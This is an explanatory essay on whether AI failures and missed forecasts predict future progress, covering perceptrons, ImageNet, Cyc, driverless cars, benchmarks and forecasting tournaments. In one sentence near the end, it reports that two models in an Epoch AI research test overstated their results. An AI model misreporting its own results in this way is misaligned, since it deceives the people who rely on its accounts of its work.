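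The physics of fusion proved much more reliable than the forecasts of when it would supply power. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. As of 2026, no fusion power station supplies electricity to a grid. In December 2022 the lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel target, which released 3.15 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2024 the managers of ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, postponed its first experiments with the full fuel mixture from 2035 to 2039.

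The missed dates are good evidence against the forecasters but weak evidence against fusion, because measurements show researchers approaching a threshold that Lawson had calculated beforehand. Researchers still have other problems to solve before they can sell electricity from a reactor, such as building walls that survive the radiation. AI has no such threshold. Its test scores have risen quickly, but nobody can calculate which score on which test would amount to human-level AI, so we can't tell from the scores how far there is to go.

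### The first-step fallacy

Progress can also stop short of the goal, just as someone who climbs a hill gets nearer to the sky but will never reach it by climbing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, warned against the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success lies on a path to the final goal. He credited the idea to Bar-Hillel.

Faster computers could do little for early AI programs that searched for solutions. If a program has ten options at each step of a plan, it has 100,000 possibilities to check for a five-step plan and ten billion for a ten-step plan. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that his computer science classes in the early 1990s all used toy problems. Students could not tell from the exercises that the database methods were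 simplified versions of ones that worked on real problems, while the AI search methods "would collapse if used in earnest".

One can tell a hard problem from a premature attempt by measuring how fast the resources required grow as the problem gets bigger. The Wrights' first flight was very short, but their lift formula also applied to larger and faster aircraft, so they had grounds to expect longer flights. Similarly, in 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors in predicting the next word fell smoothly as computing power grew, in some tests over a more than ten-millionfold range. This is good evidence that the method scales at predicting text, but it doesn't answer Dreyfus's question of whether better prediction leads all the way to human-level AI.

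Identifying the fallacy undermines one argument that a path will succeed, but it doesn't show that the path is wrong. Dreyfus went further in 2012, writing that there was no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. That autumn a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the result changed the field.

### What one layer cannot do

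Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented his perceptron in 1958. In an early demonstration, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. As *RcTorch* (2022) recounts, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious.

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it fires when

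w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. Suppose we want the perceptron to compute exclusive-or, firing when exactly one input is on. Each of the four input combinations puts a condition on w₁, w₂ and t.

| x₁ | x₂ | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

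The two middle rows together require w₁ + w₂ to be greater than 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, but the last row requires the opposite. No choice of weights satisfies every row, so more training or computing power will not help.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A fires when at least one input is on (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), and unit B fires when both are on (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5). A third unit takes their outputs and fires when A − B > 0.5. This happens when only one input is on, because B cancels A when both are.

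Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, knew that extra layers could do this. Their theorems concerned harder tasks of the same kind, such as deciding whether a picture contains an odd number of lit points. They proved that a perceptron can do this only if at least one single detector takes input from every point in the picture, so combining many small, local detectors is not enough. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, added that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a shape is all in one piece.

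Minsky and Papert also thought adding layers would probably lead nowhere. This was a guess, but many readers treated it as part of the proof about single-layer networks, as if someone had applied a theorem about unmarked rulers to marked ones.

### The years without money

*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) gives the usual account, that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* caused interest and funding to fall steeply. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they disputed this in the 1988 edition, arguing that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results.

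Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he thought other people were wasting money on networks. But he said that more than half the book was about things perceptrons could do, and he blamed the negative reading on a culture that wanted a single verdict on each type of machine. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that this reading became official because it helped to legitimise the rival approach, which used symbols and written rules and was then establishing itself.

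Few people worked on multilayer networks in the 1970s, so those years should count for little in an estimate of how hard the problem was. A sceptic who counts calendar years would include them all.

The field also lacked a way to train the hidden layer, the units between input and output. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error to calculate how much each hidden weight contributed to it. Suppose a small increase in a hidden unit's output would raise the error 0.3 times as much, and a small increase in one of its weights would raise that output 0.5 times as much. The weight then affects the error at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the procedure lowers the weight slightly. It repeats this for every weight and every example. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes gradually, but the output of Rosenblatt's units was all or nothing.

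Several people found the method independently. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) lists Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974, Yann LeCun in 1985 and David Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986. So the missing method existed a year after *Perceptrons* came out but took another sixteen years to become widely known.

Rumelhart's group trained a small network to compute exclusive-or, and it needed 2,232 presentations of the four possible input pairs. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He observed that people count a short flight as a flight but count a little intelligence as stupidity, which makes early steps in AI unusually hard to judge. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years, and they still sometimes took years to find out whether one of their hunches about the machines was true.

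### What had changed by 2012

Networks soon found a few practical uses, but interest faded again in the 1990s. Bottou (2017) writes in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)* that neural network research died a second time before it came back as deep learning. *Modeling the 3D Milky Way using Machine Learning* (2020), which reviews the history for astronomers, attributes the decline to a lack of computing power and training data.

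The revival became obvious at the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The best entry in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8 percent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3 percent, while the runner-up, which used other methods, had 26.2 percent. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4 percent, compared with about 5 percent for one careful human volunteer.

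Three things had changed since the 1980s:

- **Data:** The web supplied millions of photographs, and Fei-Fei Li's team paid people online to label them. A standard collection from the 1990s held 60,000 small images of handwritten digits for training.
- **Processors:** A network spends most of its time on multiplications that don't depend on each other. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, do thousands of these at once. Krizhevsky trained a network with 60 million weights in under a week on two gaming cards.
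- **Training methods:** Older units passed their totals through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies by that slope at every layer, so after eight layers the correction can shrink to 1/65,536 of its size, before the weights are taken into account. The 2012 network used units with a slope of 1 whenever they were active. In one of its designers' tests, this made training about six times faster.

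Jeffrey Dean of Google also credits free software, which allowed many more people to train networks.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but one experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the processors. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained plain networks with ordinary 1980s backpropagation on a graphics card, using distorted copies of the handwritten digits as extra examples. Their error rate of 0.35 percent beat every earlier published result on those digits. Kassan had written in 2006 that even with unlimited computing power "we wouldn't know what to do with it", because the programs did not exist, but for this task at least, the program had already existed for twenty years.

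### Was AI degenerating in 2006?

Kassan called AI a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a research programme is a series of theories that share a core of central claims. Its supporters protect the core and change the other assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something surprising that its rivals do not, and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. Marxism was degenerating, in Lakatos's view, because its bold predictions failed and its supporters explained each failure afterwards.

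The test is meant for theories, but AI mostly produces machines. The nearest equivalent is probably to ask whether each generation of programs can, as its builders predicted, do something that earlier programs and rival methods could not. Kassan judged the whole field together, although he had just divided it into three branches that he called mutually contradictory. If they are, they don't share a core, and each needs to be judged separately.

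His best example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to have people type common sense into a computer. Lenat predicted that by 1994 Cyc would hold 30 to 50 percent of what everybody knows, and that by 2001 it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Neither happened, and in 2002 the project's website still quoted him as saying that Cyc stood "on the threshold of success". An observer in 2006 could reasonably have called Cyc a degenerating project, and nothing since has reversed that judgement.

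Kassan was much less reliable about neural networks. He wrote that a typical one had no more than 64 inputs and usually about a hundred connections. But LeCun and colleagues had described one in 1998 with 1,024 inputs and about 60,000 adjustable weights. It misread about 1 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 12 percent for a one-layer network. Banks were using similar networks to read cheques. By 2003 the best networks misread 0.4 percent of digits.

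This was progress, but Lakatos also compared programmes with their rivals. Support vector machines, a rival method, had done nearly as well on the digits and had a better-developed mathematical theory. A fair judge in 2006 could have seen that neural networks were not degenerating, but would have had little reason to expect them to overtake everything else within ten years.

Lakatos's own circle had similar trouble. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

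Lakatos accepted that degenerating programmes can recover. Paul Feyerabend replied that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, and if they may continue, the label makes no difference to what anyone should do. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, and Feyerabend thought this conceded the point. Either way, the label describes only a programme's record so far, so it can't support the prediction Kassan based on it, that the goal would keep receding like a mirage.

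### Hooker's hardware lottery and Babbage's engine

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The losing ideas then look like failures. In Hooker's account, neural networks were held back for decades because ordinary processors were bad at the arithmetic they needed. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in pictures. A year later, another group did the same task with only two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

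Hooker's other example is Charles Babbage, who in 1837 designed a programmable mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. He never completed it, partly because he struggled to get parts made precisely enough, and nobody built a machine of that kind until electrical parts became available around the Second World War.

Babbage's simpler calculator, the Difference Engine, casts some doubt on that explanation. Between 1985 and 1991, the Science Museum in London built the calculating section of one from his drawings. The engineers kept to a precision that Victorian workshops could have achieved, and the machine worked. In Sweden, Georg and Edvard Scheutz had completed a cruder machine of the same type by 1853, while Babbage was still alive. Lack of money, quarrels with his engineer and a habit of starting new designs probably did more than imprecise parts to stop Babbage from finishing his. The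 Analytical Engine was far larger, and nobody has built a complete one, so precision or cost may well have been the decisive obstacle for that machine.

Suitable hardware can't rescue an idea that has other problems. The Fifth Generation project built machines specially for logic programming, and logic programming still lost. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) also objects to calling the matter a lottery. It argues that brains and artificial networks differ largely because different operations are efficient on their different hardware, and that both work. On this view, suiting the hardware is part of what makes an idea good, so winning that way is not luck. But that doesn't help anyone who must judge an idea before its hardware exists. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know how a losing idea would have done on different hardware.

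### Making the excuse testable

Anyone can say of any failure that it came too early, so the claim alone gives us no reason to expect success next time. A supporter of Cyc can say that it needed more people to enter facts, and an alchemist could have said that he needed a hotter furnace. Hinton later gave four reasons why neural networks had disappointed people in the 1980s: the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen the wrong starting weights and the wrong type of unit. He was probably right about all four, but he drew up the list after the networks had succeeded.

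DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is an unusually good test because its planners said at the start that expert systems had lacked computing power. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the programme, existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The planners wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. Computers became fast enough and then thousands of times faster, but expert systems still did not scale up because nobody could write and organise that much knowledge.

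The programme's self-driving vehicles were short of computing power too. They used coarse black-and-white images because their computers could not process better ones fast enough. The same line of research led to DARPA's desert races of the 2000s and then to today's driverless taxis, although these also needed laser sensors and neural networks. Both parts of the programme had failed when it ended in 1993, but blaming a lack of computing power was largely right for the vehicles and wrong for the other part.

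A proponent who wants the excuse to count should state several things before the missing input arrives:

- what is missing, and how much of it the method needs
- what the method should then be able to do, on a test chosen beforehand
- how long after the input arrives we should wait for the result
- how far the method can change and still count as the same method

If a method's proponent commits in advance to a test, a deadline and an amount of computing power, both a pass and a failure are informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that the method has failed so far only for lack of computing power. If that is the reason, it has an 80 percent chance of passing the test within five years of getting a thousand times more computing power. Otherwise, it has a 10 percent chance. A pass then raises the probability that computing power was the only obstacle from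 50 to 89 percent, and a failure lowers it to 18 percent. If the proponent can answer a failure by asking for another thousandfold increase, the result should barely change our estimate.

Moravec came fairly close to meeting these conditions. In 1997 he estimated that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions a second to match the human brain, and that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. Kassan cited the forecast as science fiction. Moravec named an amount of computing power and a date, and AI did improve dramatically as computers approached that amount. But he did not commit to a method or a test, so this progress supports his forecast only loosely.

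In 1976, American fusion planners published dates for a demonstration reactor under several budgets, ranging from 1990 with the largest to possibly never with the smallest. By the 1990s, actual spending had fallen below the smallest of these budgets, so the planners' claim that money was the missing input has never been tested.

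## Which AI failures on the sceptics' lists have since been overcome?

Programs can now do most of the language tasks that Kassan thought in 2006 they could not do, and they use neural networks, which he had dismissed as tiny. Cyc never recovered, and biologists have modelled only part of the worm he mentioned. Sceptics' claims from 2025 have held up better so far, although one of the boldest held for less than a year.

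| Year of list | Claimed failure | Overcome by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Programs can't tell who "they" are in the parade-permit sentences | Yes |
| 2006 | Programs can't use ordinary language | Mostly |
| 2006 | Artificial networks are tiny | Yes |
| 2006 | Nobody has a computer model of the worm *C. elegans* | Partly |
| 2006 | Cyc has missed its dates | No |
| 2006 | Nobody can test a large network properly | No |
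| 2025 | No language model has had a correct new idea | Yes |
| 2025 | Cars can't drive themselves on a large scale | Partly |
| 2025 | High test scores don't carry over to real work | Partly |
| 2025 | AI needs far more examples than people do | No |

Each sceptic listed things AI could not do at the time, so the number of failures overcome could only rise. Even with very slow progress, researchers would eventually have overcome a few. The number therefore matters less than how researchers overcame these failures and whether the sceptic had called them fundamental.

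### The parade permit

Kassan took his test sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence" or because "they feared violence". In the first sentence "they" means the group, and in the second it means the committee. Kassan thought this gave a program a circular problem, because it had to work out the grammar before it could find the meaning but needed the meaning to work out the grammar.

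Language models avoid the circle because they do the two jobs together. The network turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer adjusts a word's numbers according to the words around it. At first the numbers for "they" fit both the committee and the group. Over several layers, the network uses "denied" and "feared" to shift them towards the committee. It learned how far to shift them from its training text, in which people who refuse permits are often worried about trouble.

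In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues turned pairs like this into a formal test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58 percent right, when guessing would get about half. By 2019 a language model scored about 90 percent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which two of the test's designers helped write, accepts that programs had beaten the test but doubts that they had acquired common sense.

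Winograd's own sentences appear in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised the answers. WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 newer problems, makes memorisation harder. It was also filtered to remove problems that a program could solve from word associations alone. People get about 94 percent right, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 87.5 percent in 2023.

Kassan called natural language "thus far an insurmountable barrier" for AI. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a program and must say which is which. After five minutes, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person. The barrier was plainly not insurmountable, though an expert with several hours would be much harder to fool.

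Part of Kassan's diagnosis was good. He argued that real experts recognise patterns rather than follow explicit rules, so expert systems ought to be called "beginner systems". This is a strong argument against writing rules by hand, and it also favours networks that learn patterns, one of the branches of AI he had dismissed.

### Kassan's arithmetic

Kassan calculated that the human cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network. He assumed that describing one synapse, or connection between brain cells, takes at least 10,000 numbers, while an artificial connection needs only one. His figures give

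1,000 trillion synapses × 10,000 numbers = 10¹⁹ numbers

10¹⁹ ÷ 17 million artificial connections ≈ 600 billion

The figure of 17 million connections seems to be a slip. He described three layers of 64 units, with each layer connected to the next and the units of the last layer connected to one another, which makes about 12,000 connections. Multiplying four 64s together gives about 17 million.

Kimi K2, a language model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion adjustable weights. By Kassan's measure, the cortex is still ten million times more complicated, yet models of this size can write, translate and program. He estimated how much detail a brain contains, which is more than a program needs for these tasks. Some of the missing detail may still matter for tasks that models do badly, but nobody has shown that it does.

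### The worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses. Biologists had mapped its wiring by 1986, but Kassan pointed out that no one had turned the map into a working computer model.

In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated 136 of the worm's neurons, fewer than half, and connected them to a simulated body in fluid. The virtual worm zigzagged towards food, roughly as real ones do, but this was the only kind of behaviour simulated. A year earlier Francesco Randi and colleagues had stimulated the neurons of living worms one at a time and watched how the other neurons responded. The wiring map predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also signal to one another with chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

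So Kassan was right that the worm is harder to model than its size suggests. But he listed it as evidence against human-level AI, and programs learned to use language without anyone understanding the worm. The slow progress in modelling it is evidence about trying to build AI by copying a brain in detail, but very little evidence about other approaches.

### Cyc

Cyc remains a failure. Lenat expected that by 1994 it would be learning by reading online text and asking questions, so people could stop typing facts in. According to Kassan, the project's "Midterm Report" of 1990 described three possible outcomes for the end of the decade, and even the one labelled "best" was only a foundation for true AI, in 2015. Lenat's main colleague, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and later said the team had been "killing ourselves trying to create a pale shadow of what had been promised".

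Lenat kept working on Cyc until he died in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of facts and rules, and his company sold it for specialised uses, but it never came near the breadth of knowledge he had forecast for 2001. In one of his last papers, he and the AI critic Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc to a language model, which would add broad knowledge to Cyc's reasoning, which people could check.

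Cyc failed, but language models later reached one of its main goals, gaining knowledge by reading, through a rival method that used nothing from Cyc. They did so about 25 years after the date Lenat predicted. A sceptic who cites Cyc as evidence against language models is therefore citing the failure of a different approach, which language models replaced.

### Testing and reliability

Kassan's objection about testing has lasted better than his remarks on language, though it gets less attention. He noted that even a grid of 64 on-or-off inputs can take more than 18 quintillion forms, so nobody can check a network on all of them. He also thought nobody could repair a network that misbehaved, but developers now correct many faults with further training. They still can't be sure that a correction holds for inputs they haven't tried.

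*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, is a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly changed versions of the questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

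Since the questions were based on known failures, models are probably more reliable than this on ordinary easy questions. But small error rates add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 54 percent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. It can do better by checking its work, if it detects its errors.

### The claim about new ideas

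*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from November 2025, asked why language models had never produced a "correct and novel idea" in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Its author doubted that a million times more data and computing power would be enough for the first one. Within a year AI systems had helped to solve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. The claim failed faster than the sceptics' others, although it was their broadest of 2025, covering what the technology could ever do.

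The post also cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Scaling it up by as much again as companies already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. Models improved a great deal in 2026 even though nobody built a million data centres. The calculation may well be right, but the difficulty of scaling up that one method did not limit overall progress.

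Forecasting also tests the view that models only repeat what they have memorised, because answers about future events cannot be memorised. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gives him an interest in the matter, but independent results support his revised view. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, which is indistinguishable from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

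### Driverless cars

Bouchard's post listed driverless cars among the forecasts that had not come true on time. Sceptics in 2025 added that the few cars in service drove only in carefully chosen areas and had people helping remotely.

By November 2026 Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so the figures are good evidence about injuries but not about fatal crashes.

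Low crash rates also don't prove that the cars can drive anywhere a person can. On 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, as Carscoops reported. Sceptics expected unusual situations like this closure to defeat these systems, but they underestimated how much driving the cars could do despite that weakness.

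### Tests and real work

The November 2025 post argued that benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, are a poor guide to ability. They stay fixed while the world changes, and their designers choose tasks that current AI has some hope of doing. The post recommended looking at practical work instead.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had just introduced a test that meets much of this objection. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent.

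That month Epoch AI published a less flattering test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six models tasks from their own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two scored roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This supports the sceptics' complaint, since the benchmark scores did not reflect the difference in real work.

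A report that is 82 percent right also saves less than 82 percent of the work, because somebody competent has to find the errors. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, so they would be poor judges of which parts to redo. They did better on a narrower job, in which two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

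Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that an AI is human-level, because human-level AI has to do nearly all intellectual work. The index consists of freelance projects, which come with a written brief and end when the client accepts the result. Many other jobs consist largely of deciding what needs doing, or of dealing with the same people for years.

### Learning from few examples

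The post's main argument was that AI learns more slowly than humans, and it still does. Its example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. The program first copied human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post assumed, very generously, that a human professional practises 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That is about 23 years of practice, so the program needed more than 2,500 times as much.

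Language models are still far behind people at learning from limited data. A child hears or reads something like 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), roughly 100,000 times as much.

It is less clear that this prevents AI from doing most work. A company trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, so even very inefficient training can be worthwhile. Models can also learn a simple new task from a few examples in the user's request, although they usually don't retain it. The best counterargument in the post is that some skills have little training data. Few recordings of psychotherapy exist, for instance, because sessions are private. Other skills keep changing. Some StarCraft players thought AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents had learned its habits and it could not learn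 theirs.

Research is a good test for this weakness, since nobody can supply examples of a discovery in advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

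These results are surprising given those in mathematics. One likely explanation is that a proof checker gives a model quick, cheap feedback on whether a proof is correct, whereas a training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result.

### What correction do old forecasts justify?

Sceptics list missed dates as well as failed projects. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes several from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for machines that could take over scientific research, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994. That was about 24 years away, compared with about 20 for his 1959 guess.

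Muehlhauser's finding that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 is a sound reason to distrust forecasts like Good's, but it is much harder to turn into a numerical correction, because past forecasts have erred in both directions. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years and it took 39, which suggests multiplying forecasts by four, but Wilbur Wright predicted that flight would take fifty years and it took two, which suggests dividing them by 25.

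The published record is also thin. About 70 percent of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the field's founders, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from 1971 to 1992. He took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the collection.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced 95 predictions to a single date each and found that forecasters most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. They rejected a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

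That finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or another kind of argument, and Brooks, Moravec and Good each appeared in both categories. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong supplied new figures for the share of each group's predictions that fell in two ranges.

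| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a great deal. People who worked on AGI were the most optimistic, either because they knew more or because optimists choose that work. Each group is small, but all but the last favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

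Armstrong and Sotala also noted that the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest, and suspected that the newer ones shared their faults. But until someone builds human-level AI, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. Similarly, every forecast of powered flight that had failed by 1902 was too optimistic, while Wilbur Wright's forecast that it would take fifty years had not yet been proved wrong. A list of missed dates for human-level AI will therefore show over-optimism whether or not forecasters tend to be too optimistic.

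### Forecasts with known answers

Forecasts about smaller steps avoid this problem, because they can miss in either direction. The best recent record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on the topics and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI then achieved.

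| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' figures implied a chance of at most 2.3 percent that all four results would occur, since that chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. But the four are not separate surprises, because they all came from the same improvement in language models.

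The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate all technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than a formula that extended the current trend.

Enthusiasts have also made errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts by 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

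| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

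They overestimated progress on software and public concern, and underestimated three of the others. Their largest error in money terms was underestimating revenue, which is surprising because such enthusiastic people might have been expected to overestimate it. The error was partly due to an outdated starting figure in the survey, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in the year. By contrast, a 2021 review of 64 AI questions, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found slight and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon.

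Since then, forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent in the first year, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved within that year.

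The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar case from the same panel. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure.

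The panel's forecasts for AGI are much more distant. Its definition requires a system to beat nine out of ten professionals at almost all the tasks of every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, or roughly 20 percent overall. The recent misses are a reason to move the AGI forecasts earlier, but they don't show by how much, because they concern test scores and well-defined tasks. Models with similar scores can still differ at practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on benchmarks but trailed it by 17 points at Epoch's own work.
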